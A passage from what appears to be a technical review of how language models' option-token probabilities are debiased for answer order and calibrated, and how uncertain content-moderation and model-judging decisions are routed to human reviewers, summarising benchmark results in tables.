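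Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used this method to read the beliefs of seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and proved that it works exactly if the bias is additive. They assume that option $i$ receives the probability $p_i + \delta_k$ when it is in position $k$, where $p_i$ is its probability without bias. The proof has two steps:

1. In any one order, the observed probabilities sum to 1, and so do the $p_i$. The offsets $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K$ must therefore sum to zero.
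2. Over the $K$ cyclic orders, each option picks up each offset exactly once. Its average is $p_i + (\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_K)/K$, which is just $p_i$.

In the flagging example, $p$ is 0.575 and the offset for option A is 0.225. With only two options, any two readings fit this pattern, so the fit is no evidence that the bias is additive. The offset also can't be the same for every post, because adding 0.225 to a clear case's probability of 0.95 would give more than 1.

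The bias may instead add a fixed amount to the log-odds, as in the table above. Averaging the log-odds then gives "flag" 0.59 instead of 0.575, a small difference that grows when the bias is strong. Suppose the content alone would give "flag" 0.75, and the letter and position add 2 to the log-odds in one order and subtract 2 in the other. The two readings are 0.96 and 0.29, and their average is 0.62. The software would escalate this post, although averaging the log-odds would recover 0.75, which is high enough to let the model decide.

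Averaging also fails if the set of orders is unbalanced, for instance if it contains only two of the four cyclic orders. Cyclic orders also can't cancel an effect that depends on which option follows which, because they keep nearly all the same options next to each other. With two options, averaging over both orders avoids these problems because there are no other orders.

Averaging an option's probability over different orders can recover an answer even when the model always picks the same position. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-Mini which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. It answered A in all four cyclic orders, so it gave four different answers. In the three orders where "heat" was not option A, "heat" had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, against 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 for the option in position A. "Heat" has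 the highest average probability because each rival held position A only once.

### Estimating the bias once

Averaging takes two readings per case with two options and four with four. Zheng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called PriDe, which estimates the model's bias on a small sample and then divides it out of everything else. It assumes that the observed probability is proportional to a product,

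$$P_{\text{obs}}(d) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d)\,P_{\text{content}}(o),$$

where $d$ is a letter, $o$ is the option that carries it, and the prior is the model's leaning towards the letter regardless of content. The prior includes the effect of position, since A is normally also first.

PriDe reads a few questions, say 5% of them, in every cyclic order. For each of these questions, it averages the log probability of each letter over the orders. Every option has carried every letter once, so the content contributes equally to all the letters and only the prior distinguishes them. A softmax turns the averages into probabilities:

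$$P_{\text{prior}}(d) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\pi\in S}\ln P_{\text{obs}}(d \mid \pi)\right).$$

The software averages these priors over the sample. For each remaining question, it reads the letter probabilities for only one order of the options, divides each by that letter's average prior and rescales the results to sum to 1. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. For 1,000 two-option posts, it takes 1,050 readings, compared with 2,000 for reading both orders of every post.

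In the flagging example, the prior for the post is 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. Dividing by it gives "flag" a probability of 0.59 in both orders. But PriDe normally uses the average prior, which might be 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The corrected probability of "flag" would then be 0.68 as option A and 0.50 as option B. The order still matters, but both probabilities are below 0.7, so the software would escalate the post after one reading in either order.

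With two options, dividing by a fixed prior shifts the log-odds of every post by the same amount. Unlike temperature scaling, this shift can change the model's answer and the ranking of cases by confidence. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. Cyclic averaging also changed some confident answers and made the probabilities much less extreme. The priors transferred reasonably well between subjects, but the researchers recommend re-estimating them when the type of question changes.

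### What each correction leaves behind

Ok and colleagues compared these corrections in 41 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on 12 sets of questions. They distinguish the flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes with the order, from the positional skew, which is how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters. When each option visits each position equally often, an answer that stays on the same option lands on every letter equally often too. Only the changing answers can make the letter counts uneven, so

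$$\text{overall unevenness} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew},$$

where unevenness and skew are both standard deviations across letters.

PriDe lowered the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. The researchers also tried reading each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, and multiplying the two probabilities of each option, which removed about a third of the flips. The table covers questions with at least three options. "Accuracy range" is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the correct answer, and "consistently wrong" means giving the same wrong answer in every cyclic order.

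| Correction | Accuracy range | Change in accuracy | Change in share consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

Reversing the order of four options swaps A with D and B with C. This cancels a bias that declines steadily from A to D, but not one that favours A and D over B and C.

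The last column matters most for oversight. Combining two orders made many answers stable, but about two in five of the answers that stopped flipping were wrong. Software that checks only whether the combined answer is stable would miss those errors. It should also keep the reading from each order, because disagreement between them is a reason to escalate.

The study also supports the 2023 idea that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is uncertain between them. The gap between the two highest letter probabilities in a single order distinguished questions whose answers flipped from those whose answers were stable, with a median AUROC of 0.85. An ordinary confidence threshold therefore already flags many order-sensitive answers. The gap was worse at separating questions whose answers flipped from those answered consistently wrong, with an AUROC of 0.70.

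A correction that takes little compute can be enough when the model favours the same letter on nearly every question. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) compared averaging over all option orders with reweighting the letters so that none was favoured overall. When FlanT5-11B judged which of two summaries was more coherent, its accuracy was 61.6% without correction, 67.2% with reweighting and 68.9% with averaging. For Llama 2 7B on reading comprehension, the figures were 61.2%, 61.9% and 68.3%. Reweighting helped Llama 2 little because its bias varied from question to question, which one set of weights could not correct.

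### Four orders in two small models

These studies mostly measured accuracy and bias. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, also measured how averaging over option orders affects confidence. They tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 questions from each of ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. Each question had four options and appeared in eight orders: the four cyclic shifts of the original order and the four of its reverse. They read the probabilities of A to D directly after "Answer:" and rescaled them to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the four letters together held 79% of the probability in the smaller model and 73% in the larger.

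The smaller model changed its answer under at least one of the eight orders on 77% of the questions, and the larger model did so on 55%. The smaller model also chose D for 40% of its answers, where an unbiased model would choose it for 25%. The table compares a single order with the average of four cyclic orders. "Agreement" is the share of the four orders that give the same answer as the average.

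| Model | Reading | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC, probability | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | one order | 49.4% | 0.676 | 0.182 | 0.69 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | four orders | 54.7% | 0.579 | 0.032 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | one order | 67.4% | 0.914 | 0.240 | 0.78 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | four orders | 71.3% | 0.797 | 0.084 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

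Averaging removed 82% of the calibration error in the smaller model and 65% in the larger one, without using labeled data. Higher accuracy accounted for about a third of the reduction in the smaller model and a quarter in the larger one. The rest came from lower confidence.

The ranking improved much less. The chance that a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one fell from 31% to 28% in the smaller model and from 22% to 20% in the larger. This comparison is not exact, because averaging also changes some of the answers being ranked. A team that already has labelled cases could probably get much of the calibration gain by fitting a temperature, which requires no extra readings per question. The main remaining benefits of using four readings would then be better answers and a slightly better ranking.

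Ranking the answers by agreement between option orders worked almost as well as ranking them by averaged probability. Like agreement between repeated samples, agreement between orders needs neither labels nor token probabilities, but it leaves many cases tied.

Averaging did not remove all of the order sensitivity. Khan and colleagues compared the answer from the four shifts of the original order with the answer from the four reversed ones. The two answers differed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. If the bias were purely additive, as the BayesBench proof assumes, both averages would give the same probabilities and therefore the same answer. The assumption therefore doesn't hold exactly for these models.

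### What 4-bit weights do to confidence

People often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. Khan and colleagues simulated this by rounding the weights, which originally had 16 bits. At 6 bits neither model lost accuracy, and at 3 bits both were close to guessing. At 4 bits the models still worked to some extent, but the confidence from a single order became less useful:

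| Model, 4-bit weights | Reading | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC, probability | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | one order | 35.1% | 0.683 | 0.332 | 0.56 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | four orders | 47.7% | 0.391 | 0.087 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | one order | 61.8% | 0.902 | 0.284 | 0.75 | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | four orders | 66.7% | 0.748 | 0.086 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

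The smaller model lost 14 points of accuracy, but its average confidence in a single order hardly changed. It chose option A 78% of the time, and its confidence was nearly useless for ranking its answers. Averaging across orders helped a lot but left the model underconfident. At a threshold of 0.7, most of its answers would probably go to a human.

The rounding method was the simplest available, and better methods do less damage. Random noise of the same size also produced letter preferences, though their strength varied widely between runs, so rounding itself may not be the cause.

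Compression also changed which questions were sensitive to option order. The correlation between how often a question's answer flipped at 16 bits and how often it flipped at 4 bits was only 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.64 in the larger one. A company that compresses its model should therefore remeasure the model's confidence and reset the threshold.

Running two option orders with 6-bit weights used 22% less memory traffic than running one order with 16-bit weights, which matters if memory traffic is the main constraint. It was also more accurate, by 4.1 points in the smaller model and 3.2 in the larger. Running four orders with 4-bit weights used slightly more memory traffic than one order with 16-bit weights and was no more accurate.

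Khan and colleagues tested only how well these signals rank answers. They did not set thresholds or test any rule for withholding or escalating answers. Both models are also tiny by current standards, and larger models are usually less sensitive to order.

### Larger models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues moved the correct answer in MMLU questions to each position in turn. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions.

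| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The researchers conclude that larger models have much less position bias. Their results support this better for written reasoning than for direct answers, where Qwen3-235B does worse than Qwen3-8B. Option-token probabilities usually come from direct answers, so size alone is not a good reason to skip the check for position bias. Language also matters, as GPT-5.2 had a range of 20.8 points in Chinese even with written reasoning.

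A model can also be biased even if it shows little sign of it on an easy test. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, with the options in every possible order. Bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few mistakes to show a pattern, so Tamba interprets the lack of a signal as "not measurable, not unbiased". The lower limit may not apply to every model, since Qwen3-0.6B had a clear letter preference at 49% accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time on moderation is well inside the 60–95% range, even if it scores too high on MMLU for any bias to show.

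*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of leading models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers. The small models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, so the paper attributes the changes to randomness rather than position bias. Balanced gains and losses are weak evidence for that, because a model that favours one letter would show the same pattern if the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters.

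Asking a question again with the options in the same order shows how much of the change seen after reordering is random. Ok and colleagues did this with three OpenAI models that replied with a single letter. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when asked again and 1.6% when the options were reordered. The figures were 6.2% and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 16.8% and 21.0% for GPT-6 Luna. Reordering clearly added to the random variation only in Luna. With reasoning off, software can average Luna's token probabilities over both orders of a two-option question.

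*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes that reordering the options is the only workable correction for models whose probabilities are unavailable. With two options, this doubles the number of queries. A team that already samples several replies can avoid the extra queries by changing the order between samples. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used models that score texts against a rubric, and compared ten judgements in balanced orders with ten in a fixed order. Balanced orders agreed better with human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons, mainly for the most biased models, and never did detectably worse.

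## What happens when uncertain moderation and judging decisions go to people

Most of the evidence so far comes from exam and trivia questions, but an overseer is more likely to delegate judgements about text, such as whether a post breaks the rules or which of two replies is better. People often disagree about these judgements, so a reviewer who receives an uncertain case may be uncertain too.

### Six models on seven safety benchmarks

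For the *Safety-Flag* benchmark, Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The roughly 1,400 items include requests to chatbots, conversations, statements about social groups, and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters chose between "(A) flag" and "(B) do not flag" for each item. Hu used the rescaled probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

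| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | After one fitted temperature | Error rate, all items | Error rate, more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
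| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

All six models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half the items cut the calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, so a value borrowed from another model could be far off. This correction does not change the last two columns.

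If people reviewed the half of Gemma's answers with the lowest confidence, the error rate on the other half would be 8.4%, compared with 17.3% across all answers. Reviewers would see about 76% of Gemma's mistakes, compared with 50% if they reviewed a random half. With OLMo, they would see 62% of the mistakes, and a quarter of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong, even though OLMo has one of the two lowest calibration errors.

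Few moderation teams can review half of all decisions. If they reviewed only the fifth in which the model was least confident, they would see 57% of Qwen2.5-32B's mistakes, 42% of Gemma's and 25% of Llama's. A random fifth would contain 20% of the mistakes, so Llama's confidence is of little use when teams can review so few decisions.

In all six models, option-token probability ranked errors better than stated confidence or agreement among five sampled replies did. However, stated confidence had lower calibration error than option-token probability in all six (0.105 against 0.168 for Gemma, for example). The pattern was the same on exam questions.

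Hu also swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" for four of the models on three of the benchmarks. In 4 of the 12 combinations, the model's main error switched between missing harmful items and flagging harmless ones. On moral judgements, OLMo missed 80% of harmful items and flagged 3% of harmless ones before the swap, and missed 2% and flagged 73% after it. Llama still flagged too much, but its average false alarm rate on the three benchmarks dropped from 88% to 37%, so much of its apparent strictness came from the letter or position of "flag". Hu's main results use a single order, and averaging over both might change them considerably.

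### How a model that flags 85% of harmless posts can pass a check

A company that tested Llama only on known violations would miss its poor calibration on harmless items, where its calibration error is 0.730. The company would see only excellent results, with the model flagging 92% of the violations and a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful items.

With a balanced test set, the problem shows up in Llama's accuracy, but an aggregate calibration check can still miss it. After temperature scaling, Llama's calibration error is 0.118, lower than that of most uncorrected models in the table, but Llama still flags exactly the same posts. OLMo has the opposite problem. Its overall calibration error of 0.127 combines 0.063 on harmless items with 0.310 on harmful ones.

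The software can apply a different threshold to each of the model's answers, but not to harmful and harmless posts, because it can't tell which are which. Based on Hu's error rates, Gemma's "flag" answers are right about 77% of the time on a balanced set and its "do not flag" answers 91%. For OLMo the figures are 82% and 63%. A single threshold for both answers would probably accept too many of Gemma's "flag" answers and too many of OLMo's "do not flag" answers.

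The gap widens when harmful posts are rare. Let $p$ be a probability of harm that is calibrated on a balanced set, and let $\pi$ be the share of harmful posts on the platform. The corrected probability $P$ follows from

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If 1% of posts are harmful, a "flag" answer with a probability of 0.99 on the balanced scale has an even chance of being right, while a "do not flag" answer with a probability of 0.70 is right 99.6% of the time. With the earlier losses of 20 for a missed harmful post, 5 for a wrong flag and 3 for a review, review was best for $P$ between 0.15 and 0.40, which is 0.946 to 0.985 on the balanced scale. At 0.90, the software should therefore leave the post up, even though the model's answer is "flag". These figures hold only if the platform's harmful and harmless posts resemble those in the benchmark, which is doubtful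 because some benchmarks are deliberately built from confusing cases.

Real posts show a similar pattern. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. No threshold on the classifiers' scores gave both few false alarms and few misses, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. Automatically removing that whole group would take down about 21 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one, so it makes more sense to have people review it. Although these scores came from specialised classifiers rather than option tokens, the results suggest that a platform should send reviewers the posts most likely to be harmful, not those with probabilities closest to 0.5.

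### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained specifically to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Hu ran four of them on the same items, except the moral judgements, and read the probabilities each gave to its own answer words. The last column gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | AURC |
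|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |

WildGuard and Aegis look best, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed half of the harmful items. A company whose rules go beyond a guard's policy can't rely on low confidence to flag content that only the company's rules prohibit.

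*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for judging users' requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging models' replies (MD-Judge). Errors varied widely, even for the same guard. The original Llama Guard's error was 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another. When WildGuard judged replies to attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, its error ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which model had written the replies.

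On the trick requests themselves, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9% and an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 92.8%. That F1 score means at most about 13% of its answers were wrong. If both figures cover the same answers, overconfidence accounts for at most about 13 points of the calibration error, and the rest is underconfidence, which lengthens the review queue but doesn't keep mistakes from reviewers.

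Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one small benchmark and used it on the others. Their results were much weaker than Hu's, which came from fitting and testing on the same mix. WildGuard's average error on requests fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, dividing each probability by the one the guard gives for an empty input. This lowered most guards' error on requests but nearly tripled MD-Judge's error on replies.

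A guard model's probability can reflect the user's request instead of the reply it is supposed to judge. When Llama Guard 3 judged a blank reply in one test, it gave "safe" an average probability of 63% if the request was harmless and 16% if it was harmful. A guard like this could confidently flag a proper refusal of a harmful request.

### Learning when to escalate

A company with labelled cases can combine several signals instead of setting a threshold on one. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear model to predict whether a moderator model's answer was right. Its inputs were the highest option-token probability, the gap between the top two, the entropy, and the model's stated confidence. The moderator could also answer "inconclusive", either because evidence was missing or because the policy was unclear. These answers were also inputs,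 and a team can use them to decide whether to send the case to a senior reviewer or rewrite the rule.

The table shows the AUROC for predicting correctness on English texts and on short videos in 12 languages. "Best single" is the best of the top probability, the gap and the entropy.

| Model | Texts: best single | Texts: learned | Videos: best single | Videos: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
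| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

On texts, the learned score helped most where the plain probability was weakest. On videos, it often did slightly worse than the plain probability, perhaps because there were only about 800 training cases. Among the score's inputs, removing the token probabilities usually hurt results the most on texts, while removing stated confidence raised the cost by about 5% to 15%.

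Bachar and colleagues report that the learned rule cut the cost of moderating texts with GPT-4o mini from $132 to $38. Their formula overstates the saving because it counts each caught error twice, first by leaving out the error's cost and then by subtracting it. The reported scores imply about 900 decisions, of which 150 were wrong. The last two columns give the total cost without this double counting when an error costs 1 and a review costs either 0.64, as in the study, or 0.3, as in the earlier examples.

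| Rule | Sent to review | Errors caught | Errors left | Cost, review at 0.64 | Cost, review at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Gap between top two | 331 | 117 | 33 | 245 | 132 |
| Learned rule | 148 | 105 | 45 | 140 | 89 |

The learned rule caught almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews, which is a real improvement. At the study's own prices, though, it was only slightly cheaper than no review at all, and the single-signal rule was much more expensive. Chow's rule explains why. When a review costs 0.64 of an error, it is worthwhile only if the answer has less than a 36% chance of being right. (Thresholds chosen to minimise the plain cost would do somewhat better than these.)

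In these tests, written reasoning inflated confidence and harmed calibration, so Bachar and colleagues left it out. But in Hu's results, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering flagged 16.5% of harmless items, compared with 84.8% without that training, and its AURC was 0.121 rather than 0.300. The comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with that of the extra training, but it is a reason to test both with and without reasoning.

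*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) instead prompts several models to take different perspectives on a post and compares both their conclusions and their justifications. This was better than measuring uncertainty in the answers alone at finding posts on which human annotators disagree. The researchers leave measuring the effect on reviewers' workload and decisions to future work.

### Models that judge other models

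Developers often use one model to judge another's output, for example by choosing the better of two replies. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let such a judge decide only when it is confident enough that people would agree. They compared three confidence signals by AUROC on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot replies with human preferences.

| Signal | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral-7B |
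|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen label | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.457 |
| Stated confidence | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.490 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.723 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

To simulate annotators, the software puts a few judgements by one human annotator into the prompt and reads the label probabilities. It repeats this with other annotators' judgements, using five prompts in all, and averages the probabilities. This method cut GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. The plain label probability did much worse here than on exam questions, probably because knowing a fact is different from predicting what most people will prefer.

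Jung and colleagues then set a threshold using 500 cases with known human preferences. They start with a very high threshold and lower it gradually. At each step they calculate a 90% confidence upper limit on the rate of disagreement with people, and they stop before this limit exceeds the target. For example, if the target is 10% and a threshold keeps 100 cases, 5 disagreements give a limit of about 9%, so they can lower the threshold further, but 6 give a limit just over 10%, so they stop.

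If a judge model's confidence in a case is too low, the case goes to a stronger, more expensive model, and cases that remain after the last model are left undecided. On paired summaries with a target of 90% agreement, this chain of judges decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 Turbo alone, with an uncalibrated confidence threshold of 0.9, decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of trials. A 2026 follow-up, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, trains a separate confidence estimator and meets such targets even more often.

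Calling a stronger judge doesn't help on tasks where all the judges fail. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the highest label probability to decide when to call a stronger model. On prose without a reference answer, every judge it tested was confident but performed close to chance.

People may also find the cases that judges leave undecided hard. In Jung and colleagues' tests on chatbot conversations, an average of 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on the cases the judges decided, compared with 81.5% on the cases the judges left undecided. Studies of judges seldom test how well people handle these cases. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), for instance, an uncertain judge searches the web and flags the case for human review if it is still unsure, but no one reviewed the flagged cases.

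### How accurate are the reviewers?

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind sent uncertain cases to people. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI rater with a search engine judged every sentence 50 times, and the share of samples that agreed served as its confidence. This is sampling agreement, not an option-token probability, but the escalation rule is the same.

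The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several human raters 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the order reversed. People were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. If $e$ is the share of cases sent to people, and $h$ and $a$ are the human and AI accuracy on those cases, the combined accuracy is

$$87.7\% + e\,(h-a) = 87.7\% + 0.146 \times 10.8\% \approx 89.3\%.$$

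Reviewers who were always right would have raised accuracy to 93.5%. The AI's confident errors matter even more than the reviewers' errors, since about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were on sentences that this rule did not send to a human. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which inflates the result slightly.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that found no such gain. It used judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive replies and biased statements. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the group or the model had it would have given 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence signals and human assistance. Even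 with the best routing rule for each, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than using only the people or only the model, whichever was better. The signals for Sonnet and Gemini were stated confidence and sampling, not option-token probabilities, which might have done better.

The human side was probably a larger obstacle. People were right on 76% of the items that Sonnet got right and on only 37% of those it got wrong. Suppose that Sonnet is wrong on a share $w$ of the cases in a review queue, and that these two rates hold there. Review then improves accuracy only when

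$$0.76(1-w) + 0.37w > 1-w, \quad\text{that is, when } w > 0.39.$$

In DeepMind's study, the AI was right on 60.5% of the escalated sentences. Reviewers like those in the 2026 study would have been right on about 61%, practically the same as the AI. DeepMind's raters were right on 71.3%, which made escalation worthwhile. A company therefore needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases they will receive, because their average accuracy can be badly misleading.

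### What reviewers see

Help from the AI can make reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. When Shi and colleagues showed people Sonnet's three best answers with reasons, people's accuracy on items Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy rose on items Sonnet had got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance on the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made people follow it when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With that assistance and several raters per sentence, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. It seems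 safest to use the option-token probability to choose which cases people review, but not to show it to them.

Telling people that a model has deferred to them can affect their decisions even when its answer is hidden. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. On the difficult decisions, the clinicians were right 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when shown wrong AI predictions. When the software instead showed a message that the model "defers to you", accuracy partly recovered, but the clinicians left out needed treatments more often than when they worked alone. A moderator who learns that the model was unsure might similarly become more reluctant to remove a post, although the study covers only medicine.

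### How much work escalation creates

Escalated cases can take longer than average ones. DeepMind's raters completed 25.2 ratings an hour on the full set of sentences, but about 14.2 an hour on those with lower AI confidence. They spent some of the extra time reading the assistance. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, rating the full set would take about 420 hours. Rating only the 280 uncertain sentences, 15% of the set, would take about 110 hours, or 26% of that time.

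Sending fewer decisions to people saves more labour but catches fewer errors. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a system that looks for animals in wildlife camera photographs and sends 1% of the photographs to people. This cuts their monthly work from about 302 hours to 3. The model was right on 57.7% of the photographs it sent to people and 97.8% of those it handled itself. In a test on about 150,000 photographs, people would have received roughly 550 of the model's 3,800 mistakes.

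On social media, the number of reviewers can matter more than the choice of signal. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review queue that ranks tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With as many moderators as Twitter had reported, reviewing tweets shortly after posting would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

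## Who applies the threshold, and whether it holds on new questions

In most of the examples so far, software compares the model's probability with a threshold that isn't in the prompt. A company could instead put the threshold in the prompt, such as by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% sure, and let the model decide which cases to pass to a human. This can be done even when the interface hides token probabilities, and changing the threshold only requires editing a sentence. But it is useful only if the model's decisions follow the threshold in the prompt.

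### Stating the threshold in the prompt

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores $t$, so by Chow's rule the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$.

The tests covered 12 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each family had one checkpoint from after supervised training, one from after preference training, and one of the final model. The tests used short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Some prompts also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained, on average, over 500 questions.

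| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

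An abstention rate of 93% can rise by at most 7 percentage points. But Moon also tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the same line. The higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

Many individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that abstains at a threshold of 0.5 should not answer the same question at 0.9. Without the extra line, the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case. The wording of the threshold instruction affected abstention more than the number in it. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%, while a prompt that allowed "I don't know" but gave no threshold produced 55%.

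The models might fail because they cannot estimate their chance of being right, or because they do not compare it with the threshold. Moon tested the second possibility with a prompt that showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but raising the threshold still changed its abstention rate on its own answers by only 3.4 points.

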